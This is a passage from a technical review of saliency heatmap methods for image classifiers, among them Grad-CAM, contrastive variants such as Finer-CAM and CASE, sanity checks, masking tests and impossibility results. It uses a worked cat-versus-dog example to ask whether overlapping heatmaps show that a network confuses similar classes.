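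S(c) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ × Iᵢ + constant, where gᵢ = ∂S(c)/∂Iᵢ

The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the class score changes with pixel value i. For each pixel, the heatmap shows the largest absolute value of g among the red, green and blue values. The absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel can look equally bright whether increasing its value raises or lowers the score.

Most comparisons between classes use a coarser method, Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced. It works with the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of with pixels:

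1. The network processes the photograph, and the software records the activation A(k,i,j) of each channel k at each position (i,j).
2. The software calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each of these activations.
3. It averages each channel's gradients over all Z positions, which gives the channel one weight for class c: α(c,k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂A(k,i,j)
4. At each position, it adds up the weighted activations and sets negative totals to zero: L(c,i,j) = max(0, Σₖ α(c,k) × A(k,i,j))
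5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

In a network that adds up each channel over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same at every position and equals the final-layer weight w(c,k). So α(c,k) = w(c,k), and the map before clipping is the class score broken down by position. Many networks average the activations instead, which makes every α smaller by the same factor but doesn't change the pattern. For such networks, Grad-CAM produces the same maps that Zhou and colleagues drew directly from the weights. Because it uses gradients, it also works on other designs.

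Two classes with similar final-layer weights must therefore have similar maps on every photograph. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical. The blue body raised both scores and dominated both maps.

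Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet outputs a 7 × 7 grid, so each value stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) calculate in *CAMERAS* that 99.9% of the values in the finished map come from interpolation. If a cat's eyes and muzzle fall within one block, comparing the maps cannot separate them.

### Overlap on misclassified pictures

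In *Sharpen Focus*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) collected ImageNet pictures that a VGG-19 had misclassified and drew Grad-CAM maps for the five most probable classes for each picture. The maps were fairly well centred on the object, but the maps for the true class and the wrong top prediction overlapped heavily. They call this visual confusion and argue that misclassifications come from patterns that several classes share.

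Their evidence for the overlap is a set of example pictures, so it doesn't show how common the overlap is or whether it is greater for errors than for correct answers. In another of their examples, a network's maps for "treadmill", "basketball hoop" and "tripod" all highlighted the centre of the same picture, which suggests that classes need not look much alike for their maps to overlap. The three objects may share metal poles or frames, but the maps would also overlap if the method were too coarse to separate the parts of a central object.

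To measure the overlap, Wang and colleagues compare the map of the true class, L(t), with the map of the most probable other class, L(o):

overlap = 2 × Σᵢⱼ min[L(t,i,j), L(o,i,j)] × M(i,j) / Σᵢⱼ [L(t,i,j) + L(o,i,j)]

The factor M is a mask that limits the comparison to the object. It is close to 1 where the true-class map exceeds 55% of its maximum and close to 0 elsewhere. Without the mask, the measure is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no bright region in common. With the mask, even identical maps can score well below 1 because the mask applies only to the numerator, so the example below uses the unmasked version.

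Wang and colleagues also drew maps from an earlier layer. These overlapped less, but they were noisier and highlighted more of the background. Noise that differs between two maps also reduces their overlap, so less overlap does not necessarily mean that the network separates the classes better.

Sharper maps are a more promising way to measure how much of the overlap is due to coarseness. To produce such maps, Jalwana and colleagues enlarged each picture to several sizes, averaged the activations and gradients across the copies, and kept a separate gradient for every position. In their examples, the maps for chain-link fences marked individual knots, while those for swings marked longer stretches of chain. These were selected examples of each class, and none compared the maps of two competing classes for one misclassified picture.

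### A cat, a dog and four regions

Suppose a photograph of a cat is divided into four regions. The face is at the top left, fur is at the bottom left, pointed ears are at the top right, and the bottom right is empty. Three channels each detect one of these features, and each responds only in the region containing its feature. All the numbers are invented.

| Region | Feature | Activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Cat map | Dog map | Dog minus cat |
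|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Face | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Bottom left | Fur | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Top right | Pointed ears | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Bottom right | None | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 6.2 | 6.6 | +0.4 |

The network wrongly predicts "dog", which scores 6.6 against 6.2 for the true class. The smaller map values from each region add up to 5.8, so the overlap between the two maps is 2 × 5.8 / (6.6 + 6.2) = 0.91. Both maps are brightest at the face, dimmer at the fur and faint at the ears.

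The last column explains the error better. The fur adds equally to both scores, the face favours dog by 0.8, and the ears favour cat by only 0.4. The face caused the mistake because the network gave it slightly too much weight for dog. The face also adds four points to both scores, but these cancel out and don't affect the answer.

Now suppose that with further training the network starts to use the ears, and their weights change to 1.6 for cat and −0.4 for dog. The cat score rises to 7.2 and the dog score falls to 6.0, so the network classifies the image correctly. The dog map shows the ears' negative value as zero, which makes the overlap 2 × 5.6 / 13.6 = 0.82. Counting only these two classes, the network has gone from a 60% probability for dog to 77% for cat, but the face is still bright in both heatmaps.

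Overlap can also change while the network's output stays the same. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the fur weights in the first version of the example were 10 higher for every class, dog would still lead by 0.4, but fur would dominate both maps and the overlap would rise from 0.91 to 0.98.

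Two heatmaps can have no overlap even when the network gives the two classes almost equal scores. For example, if a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the cat map may mark only the left half and the dog map only the right half. Overlap therefore measures how similarly the support for two classes is spread over the picture, not how much the network confuses them.

### The same region but different features

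Even when two maps correctly mark the same region, the network may have used different features there for each class. The first version of the example could have two channels at the same position instead of the single face channel, both with activation 4. One detects a short nose and has a weight of 1.0 for cat and 0 for dog. The other detects a long muzzle and has a weight of 0 for cat and 1.2 for dog.

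The top-left values are again 4.0 and 4.8, so both maps and their overlap are unchanged. But the classes no longer share any facial feature. The error now occurs because the network detects both a short nose and a long muzzle in the same face.

Subtracting the maps doesn't show this either, since the difference at the top left is still 0.8. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to compare each channel's weights for the two classes before the method adds the channels together. For Grad-CAM, these weights are already available from step 3, but the finished heatmap doesn't show them.

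### Maps of the difference between two scores

A contrastive heatmap marks what favours one class over another. The most direct version replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with the difference between two scores. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, each channel's weight becomes

α(a,k) − γ × α(b,k)

where a is the class to explain, b is the class to compare it with, and γ is the strength of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues call this method Finer-CAM. With γ = 0 it is ordinary Grad-CAM, and with γ = 1 it explains the exact difference between the scores.

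Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result. Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values from each map, and software usually rescales each map to its own maximum before displaying it. In the first version of the cat example, rescaling gives the face a value of 1 in both maps, so subtraction removes the region that decided the answer. The cat map is then slightly higher at the fur and ears, and no region appears to favour dog, the class that won. Zhang and colleagues also found that subtracting finished maps produced noisy pictures.

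By default, however, Finer-CAM does not explain the exact difference, because Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6. They also average the comparisons with the three most similar classes. With γ at 0.6 and dog as the only comparison class, the cat map has values of 1.12 for the face, 0.64 for the fur and 0.48 for the ears. The face is still brightest, although it favours dog. A moderate γ produces maps that show more of the object, but a bright region in them doesn't necessarily favour the class being explained.

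Zhang and colleagues hid the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much further the probability of the explained class fell than that of its closest rival. On a set of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. On a set of car models, it was 0.055 and 0.060. The improvement was consistent but small, and the test favors Finer-CAM because it measures what the method is designed to find. On the birds, the drop rose to 0.198 when they compared the explained class only with the second most probable class, but comparing it only with the fourth gave 0.174, no better than without any comparison. So a contrastive map helps to explain an error only if it compares the classes the classifier confused.

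### Gradients of the probability

Choosing a single rival is awkward when several classes are close. Wang and Wang avoid the choice by calculating the gradient of the softmax probability P(a) instead of the score S(a). This gives each channel a weight proportional to

α(a,k) − Σ_b r(b) × α(b,k), where r(b) = exp(S(b)) / Σ_c exp(S(c))

Both sums run over all classes except a. The shares r(b) add up to one, and the classes with the highest scores get most of the weight. If the example included a truck score of 1 alongside the dog score of 6.6, dog would get 99.6% of the weight in the comparison for cat. The map shows which regions raise the probability of a class, taking all the other classes into account, whereas an ordinary map shows which regions raise its score.

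Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities when they generated artificial images to represent a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on one class alone. This dependence on other classes' scores is an advantage when explaining why a classifier chose one class over another.

In an example from Wang and Wang, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 22% probability of being an albatross and a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar, a similar seabird. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang blurred the regions that each type of map marked as counting against albatross, which should have raised the albatross probability. It fell below 5% with the ordinary map but rose to 83.5% with the contrastive map.

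That example is a single chosen picture, but Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study's main experiments with their own code and found similar results. They trained a VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species and selected pictures whose second most probable class, the runner-up, had a probability above 10%. The runner-up's probability averaged 0.29 when they counted only the top two classes. The table shows how that average changed when they kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as evidence for or against the runner-up and blurred the rest.

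| Regions kept | Expected change | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the runner-up | Rise | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Against the runner-up | Fall | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the ordinary map, the probability of the runner-up class rose in both cases. Blurring may push the network toward giving the two classes equal probability regardless of which regions remain, and the ordinary map did little to counteract this.

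Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed that tiny changes to pixels could raise a class's raw score without raising its probability, and that only some contrastive methods avoided this problem. Subtracting the average of all other classes did not avoid it. With hundreds of classes, nearly all of the average comes from classes that were never likely predictions, and the resulting maps looked almost the same as ordinary ones.

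Some details did not reproduce. The new heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because the original paper did not explain how its heatmaps were coloured. One of its equations was wrong, and the pixel changes were three times as large as it stated. These problems affect how the maps look and how easily others can repeat the work more than the main finding.

When two classes receive most of the predicted probability, their contrastive maps are nearly negatives of each other, because evidence for one class counts against the other. The maps' positive regions therefore barely overlap even when the network confuses the two classes, so a lack of overlap is not evidence that the network separates them well.

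### Why one class rather than another

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, start from the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the network's answer and Q is an alternative. They calculate the loss as if the alternative were the correct label, then use its gradients as the channel weights in Grad-CAM. If b is the alternative, the cross-entropy loss is −log P(b), and the softmax formula gives each channel the weight

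Σ_c P(c) × α(c,k) − α(b,k)

The first part is the average of the channel's weights over all classes, weighted by the class probabilities. If the network is nearly certain of its answer a, this average is close to α(a,k), so the map is close to the score-difference map. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, the map is the score-difference map multiplied by the probability of a.

In one example, a network correctly recognised a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, and Grad-CAM marked its body. When the alternative was a flamingo, the contrastive map marked the neck, which is long and S-shaped in flamingos but not in spoonbills. For a bull mastiff compared with a boxer, another dog breed, the map marked the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues also drew maps comparing the bull mastiff with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes, and found that most of the maps were alike. The dog's whole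 face distinguishes it from a golf ball or a minibus, so those comparisons add little to an ordinary map.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also used the network's own answer as the alternative, so that the map marked what kept the network from being more confident. When the network answered "dog" for a picture of a dog and a cat, the map marked the cat. Such examples are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by altering the marked regions. A bright neck on a flamingo could mean that the network had learned the shape of flamingos' necks, or something about the colour or background there.

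### Removing a shared direction

CASE, which Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, developed, chooses the classes for comparison from the confusion matrix. For class u, it selects the classes with which the network most often confuses u on a separate set of pictures. It then averages their gradients. Writing g(u) for the list of gradients of class u's score and ḡ for the average list, it calculates

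g⊥(u) = g(u) − [g(u)·ḡ / (‖ḡ‖² + ε)] × ḡ

Here g(u)·ḡ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, ‖ḡ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ḡ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the projection removes the part of g(u) that points in the same direction as ḡ. CASE multiplies what is left by the activations and, like Grad-CAM, sets negative totals to zero.

Projection differs from subtracting one score from another because it removes a direction, regardless of how strong the rivals' support is. If every dog weight doubled, the dog score would double, but CASE would give almost exactly the same map for cat. The table compares the methods on the first version of the cat example, with cat and dog as the only classes, before clipping.

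| Method | Question | Face | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for cat | What supports cat? | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Score difference | What favours cat over dog, and by how much? | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of P(cat) | What raises the probability of cat? | −0.19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Loss with cat as the alternative | Why dog, rather than cat? | 0.48 | 0 | −0.24 |
| CASE for cat | Which support for cat is not in the same direction as support for dog? | −0.44 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

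The second, third and fourth methods give the same pattern, apart from its scale and sign. The CASE pattern differs slightly, because fur favours cat a little even though fur has equal weights for the two classes. The CASE values add up to +0.10 although cat loses by 0.4, so they don't show which class won. CASE can suggest which features distinctively support a class, but only the score difference accounts exactly for the error.

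Choosing rivals from the confusion matrix can also go wrong when errors are mostly one-way. Birchfield's small network often classified trucks as cars but hardly ever cars as trucks. Suppose CASE explains the "car" score for one of those trucks using a single rival. If the rival is the class that real cars are most often mistaken for, it will be cat instead of truck.

The projection can also leave almost nothing if the gradients for a class point in nearly the same direction as those of its rivals. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which less than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient remained. That threshold is lenient, because a map with only a thousandth remaining would pass and could look just as bright after the software rescaled it. The check also covered only correctly classified pictures and fully trained networks. Nearly parallel gradients are more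 likely early in training, when the weights of similar classes are most alike.

### Heatmaps during training

There is little direct evidence on heatmaps early in training. A suitable study would run the same photographs through successive checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and, at each one, compare the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for the class it wrongly predicted. None of the studies below did this, but each is relevant to what such a comparison might find.

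In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) compared heatmaps from partly trained networks with those from the same networks at the end of training. They tested convolutional networks and transformers on five image datasets, and used a standard image similarity index to measure how similar the maps were. As accuracy rose, the maps became significantly more like the final ones for both Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image.

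This shows that the maps change along with the network, but not that they move toward distinguishing features, because the final map may mark mostly features the classes share. Daroya and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM tends to mark large areas, which makes changes in the network harder to see. On their overall measure of reliability, Grad-CAM scored 62% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but only 44% on a set of similar bird species, where comparing maps would be most useful.

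In *Integral Object Mining via Online Attention Accumulation*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2019) observed that a classifier's maps keep shifting from one part of an object to another during training. They combined maps from many points in training to cover the whole object. Because of this drift, when we compare heatmaps for two classes, a difference between two checkpoints may not reflect a lasting change in what the network relies on.

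The feature behind a bright region can also change during training. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) follows individual units as networks learn. One unit that became important for recognising goldfinches first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. A heatmap could mark a bird's head at two checkpoints even though the network was detecting different things there.

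*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) is the closest match to the missing study, but it uses mathematical curves instead of photographs. It describes a small convolutional network that sorts the curves into two classes, using a list of numbers for each curve. After the first epoch, the average gradient maps for the two classes were noise. By the fourth, they were smooth and nearly opposite, so whatever raised one class's score lowered the other's.

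The training rule alone would tend to produce opposite maps, so they are not enough to conclude that the network is learning to separate the two classes. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, each update changes the two classes' final-layer weights by equal and opposite amounts. As these changes outgrow the random starting values, the two sets of weights become nearly opposite, whichever features the network has learned.

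With more than two classes, the changes in weight only have to balance across all the classes together. Cat and dog can both gain weight for fur while car and truck lose it. Maps for cat and dog may therefore overlap partly because the network had to tell both animals from vehicles. By this reasoning, a network trained only on cats and dogs should produce nearly opposite cat and dog maps for the same photograph. This simple experiment would show how much the overlap depends on the other classes in the training set.

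Filus and Żarski recorded that the similarity of class templates rose and then fell. Grad-CAM maps at the last layer depend directly on these final-layer weights, so a study of early heatmaps should find that the overlap between similar classes also rises and then falls. The fall may be hard to detect. In the cat example, correcting the error lowered the overlap only from 0.91 to 0.82, and the drift described by Jiang and colleagues could easily hide a change of that size in a single photograph.

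## Whether heatmaps can tell similar classes apart

Heatmaps for two classes can overlap because the network relies on the same part of the picture for both, or because the method produces nearly the same map for any class. An edge detector, for example, marks the outlines in a photograph without using a network, so its maps for cat and truck would be identical.

Grad-CAM, by contrast, follows the final-layer weights exactly in many networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked this on a DenseNet-121 convolutional network that reads chest X-rays. Maps calculated from the weights differed from the Grad-CAM maps by at most 0.00002, on a scale where the brightest value was about 31. In a network like this, overlap between two maps reflects the network's weights and activations.

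To find out which explanation applies, researchers change the class, the network or the picture and check whether the heatmap changes as it should.

### A test with the two most probable classes

Williamson and colleagues, who developed the contrastive method CASE, also measured how much heatmaps change with the class. They sampled 1,000 validation pictures for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each picture, they drew one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable. They then took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated what percentage of those pixels the two maps shared. Identical maps would share 100%, and two random selections of pixels would share 5% on average.

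They compared these shares with 50% using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account how far each picture's share lies above or below 50%. The null hypothesis was that the median overlap is 50% or more, so a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that a method produces different maps for the two classes. The table shows the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. The methods listed below Grad-CAM, except CASE, are variants of it that calculate the weights differently.

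| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.02 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

A high p-value alone doesn't prove that a method ignores the class, because the data may be too variable to tell. This may be true of Grad-CAM's 0.87 on ConvNeXt. Its values of 1 on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are stronger evidence. In a one-sided test, they mean that the overlaps were clearly on the other side of the reference value, in this case above 50%, so the brightest regions of the two Grad-CAM maps typically shared more than half their pixels.

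Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues drew the maps from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for an average class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active, Grad-CAM failed with a p-value of 1, and only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. Grad-CAM also passed at the convolutional layer on all five DenseNets that they retrained on CIFAR-100, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the original result.

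Williamson and colleagues conclude that the sparse layer holds especially class-specific features, but the network's design could also explain why the maps for the two classes differ. Each layer in a DenseNet adds its channels to those of earlier layers, and the last convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. A map drawn at that layer leaves out most of the evidence for both classes, including much of what they may share, so the maps can differ even if the classes rely on largely the same features.

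### When two maps ought to overlap

Accurate maps for two classes sometimes have to overlap, but the test treats overlap as a fault. In the earlier example with four regions, the maps for cat and dog were exact and still overlapped heavily, because the face contributed most to both scores. To avoid the overlap, a method would have had to hide the largest contribution to at least one score. Low overlap is a reasonable requirement for a map of what favours cat over dog, but not for a map of what supports cat.

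A method can also achieve low overlap without explaining anything. One that coloured pixels at random would share about 5% of its brightest pixels between classes and pass easily. A method with a median overlap of 49%, almost ten times the chance level, would also pass.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid also affects the result. On a ResNet-50, 5% of the picture covers only about two and a half cells, so whether two maps agree depends largely on whether their peaks fall in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. Even if the cat score depended on the ears and the dog score on the muzzle, the peaks might coincide in a photograph where the head is small.

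Finally, the test left out every misclassified picture, although people most want to compare the two classes in those pictures. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies tree species from photographs of bark, provides some evidence on errors. When the network was wrong, the heatmaps for the true and predicted species fell on the same patch of bark. The paper concludes that the network used the right part of the picture but couldn't tell the species apart. However, bark covers most of each photograph, so there were few other places the two heatmaps could fall. The probabilities are better evidence, because over 88 errors the network gave the wrong species an average of 0.55 and the right one 0.20, and the right species came second in about three-quarters of them.

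### A husky and a flute

If heatmaps overlapped only because classes share features, maps for unrelated classes should differ. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same. Rudin objects to showing heatmaps only for the correct class. A "husky" heatmap that highlights the dog does not confirm that the network recognised it, because the map might look the same for every class, even in a network that is always wrong.

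The example is a single picture, and rescaling each map to its own maximum may exaggerate the similarity. The dog may have contributed almost nothing to the flute score. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) notes about its own heatmaps of mineral grains that readers can't compare the strength of maps rescaled separately.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared heatmaps for unrelated classes. They ran 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, through a VGG-16 and drew maps of each picture for its most and least probable classes. For one picture, these were Welsh corgi and black widow spider. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 when both rank the pixels in the same order.

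Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation had correlations close to 1 at every layer. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients as Simonyan and colleagues did, but discards negative values at each step on the way back to the pixels. Excitation backpropagation passes a fixed total of credit backwards through the layers. With either method, an overlap between cat and dog maps is not evidence of shared features, because the spider map would look much the same.

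Grad-CAM's correlations were negative, so its maps did depend on the class. Regions that supported the most probable class tended to count against the least probable one. Much of the overlap Williamson and colleagues found with Grad-CAM therefore probably comes from the networks, whose weights for the top two classes are often similar. The comparison is loose, since one study correlated whole maps and the other compared only the brightest pixels. A better study would draw separate maps of each picture for the predicted class, the runner-up and an unrelated class.

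In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) help explain why some methods ignore the class. They examined eight methods that replace the ordinary gradient with other rules for passing credit backwards, including the two that failed in Rebuffi's comparison. For all but DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights in later layers. A network's scores for cat and dog differ only because of the weights in its final layer, so a method that ignores those weights can't tell the two classes apart.

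Grad-CAM loses class information in a different way when a researcher applies it to an earlier layer, perhaps to get a finer grid. It averages each channel's gradient over the whole picture, so every position receives the same channel weights. If that layer's channels respond to both dogs and cats, the map will mark both animals. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by checking whether a map's brightest point fell on the right object. At most layers of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse than always choosing the centre of the picture.

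### Scrambling the network

A heatmap should also change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two checks:

- **Random weights:** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the heatmap at each stage.
- **Random labels:** They trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

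Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The failing methods' maps of a junco, a small bird, hardly changed even when every weight in the network, Inception v3, was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. But on one of the paper's similarity measures, Grad-CAM's maps for that network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

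Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that saliency methods' failures on sanity checks may be due to the images used. Most ImageNet images have one object near the centre. If even an untrained network responds mainly to that object, its heatmap will resemble the correct one, and a good method will seem to fail.

Yona and Greenfeld trained a ResNet-18 on pictures that each combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check, which tests whether a method's heatmaps differ between trained and untrained networks. Plain gradients passed too. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the check, once corrected by using these combined pictures, is too easy to pass to be much use for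 choosing between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is that noisy maps do well on the check. Methods score higher the more their maps change, and they proved that maps of unrelated random values achieve nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients may therefore pass partly because their maps look noisy.

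The other problem is that randomising the last layers leaves much of the network working. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make the lake affect the output, so a correct heatmap should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores, because the design also carries activations past each layer. They also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they blurred the marked regions and measured the effect on the network's output.

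These replies weaken the case against using guided backpropagation to find what matters in a picture. They don't make it useful for comparing classes, because Rebuffi's test changed only the class and left the network intact. Similarly, Grad-CAM can depend on the weights and still produce nearly the same map for cat and dog.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) tests whether heatmaps of mammograms are less reliable for dense tissue. To trace the cause of any gap in reliability, it also calculates a map from the image alone, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, and draws heatmaps from networks with random weights. If a heatmap method has a larger gap than the image-only map, the image can't be the whole explanation. If the gap remains with random weights, it doesn't depend on anything the network learned. The same controls would suit a study of cats and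 dogs, because if the heatmaps for the two classes overlap just as much with random weights, the overlap can't come from learned features.

### Hiding the bright regions

Another way to test a heatmap is to hide its brightest region and measure how much the network's confidence falls. Williamson and colleagues did this with the brightest 5% of pixels, partly to check that CASE hadn't achieved low overlap by marking irrelevant places. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG-19, the average fall in the probability of the predicted class was as follows.

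| Method | Fall in probability | Compared with CASE |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.154 | Significantly larger |
| Score-CAM | 0.147 | Significantly larger |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.135 | No significant difference |
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | No significant difference |
| CASE | 0.132 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.102 | Significantly smaller |

The paper's discussion lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE, but its figures show that CASE beat Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM and Score-CAM, the two methods that did beat CASE, had both failed the overlap test on this network. Williamson and colleagues explain that the regions that distinguish two classes are not always those that affect confidence most.

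The score formula shows why the two tests can conflict. Hiding a cat's face removes support that cat shares with dog, so the gap between their scores may barely change. But the face also separates cat from hundreds of other classes, so the probability of cat falls. A method can therefore score well on a masking test based on that probability alone by marking shared features. The relative drop that Zhang and colleagues used is better suited to studying confusions because it compares the explained class with its closest rival.

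The result also depends on the size of the hidden patches, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the predicted class or the true one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans. The last choice matters most for misclassified images, where the two classes differ. Scores from different networks are also hard to compare. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), hiding the top 10% of pixels lowered confidence by 0.05 in one network and by 0.49 in another, a small vision transformer.

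A method can even pass one check and fail another on the same network. The Grad-CAM maps in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which diagnoses plant diseases from photographs of leaves, depended on the learned weights. Yet removing the pixels that were brightest in the maps first lowered the network's confidence more slowly than removing pixels at random. According to the paper, this happened because the leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one bright patch can still leave plenty of diseased leaf. The same could happen with fur, which often covers most of a cat.

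Heatmaps can't be checked against a known right answer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can mark where an object is, but not, in advance, which evidence a network uses. If a network recognises boats by the water, a correct heatmap would highlight the water and look wrong on a test that rewards marking boats.

### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Some of the limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its credits for all features add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for a set of reference pictures. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of the features' separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its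 own effect. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

Suppose a cat score depends only on the amount of fur, and the method compares a picture that has 4 units of fur with a blank one. In network A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 4. In network B, it rises from 0 to 6 at 3 units of fur, then falls to 4 at 4 units. Completeness requires a credit of 4 for fur in both networks. But slightly more fur would raise the score in A and lower it in B, so we can't tell from the credit which effect more fur would have.

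Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the picture that a user might want to distinguish, as long as the range of possible networks is wide enough, which it is for ordinary neural networks. Without further assumptions, conclusions from a complete and linear method are not guaranteed to be better than guesses.

A worst-case proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including CIFAR-10, and tested whether the credit given to a pixel showed how the output would respond to a small change in it. On images, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other local methods all did little better than chance. These tests looked at single pixels, while people read heatmaps by region. They also didn't include Grad-CAM, which isn't complete in this sense because it sets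 negative totals to zero. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

Instead, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the picture many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a network's sensitivity to a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

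*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, using the proof checker Lean, that when features tend to occur together, a ranking of them can't be both faithful to each network and stable across networks. Suppose that nearly all the orange cats in a training set are also striped. Two equally accurate networks could then rely on different features, one mainly on colour and the other mainly on stripes, and any fixed ranking of the two features would be wrong about at least one network. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked. An explanation of one particular network can still be correct, but it is risky to generalise from it to other networks trained on the same pictures.

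### Colour and texture in the same place

A heatmap can mark the right place without revealing which features the network used there, as the short nose and the long muzzle showed. Colour and texture are especially hard to separate because both belong to the same surface. A heatmap would mark a strawberry whether GoogLeNet relied more on its detector for red or on those for dots and bumps. Alsallakh and colleagues needed greyscale pictures to show how much the network depended on colour.

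If the cat and dog heatmaps both mark a cat's side, one class's score may depend on the colour of the coat and the other's on its texture. Rudin argues more generally that users can know which part of an image a network uses without knowing how it uses that part.

Even the location a heatmap shows is approximate. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that couldn't use the lower part of any picture. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives still gave positive values to regions there. In ordinary networks, location is unreliable partly because each cell of a deep layer draws on a much larger area of the picture than the block the heatmap assigns to it, as *FAME* (2026) found. A bright cell over a cat's ear may reflect the cat's eyes or the background.

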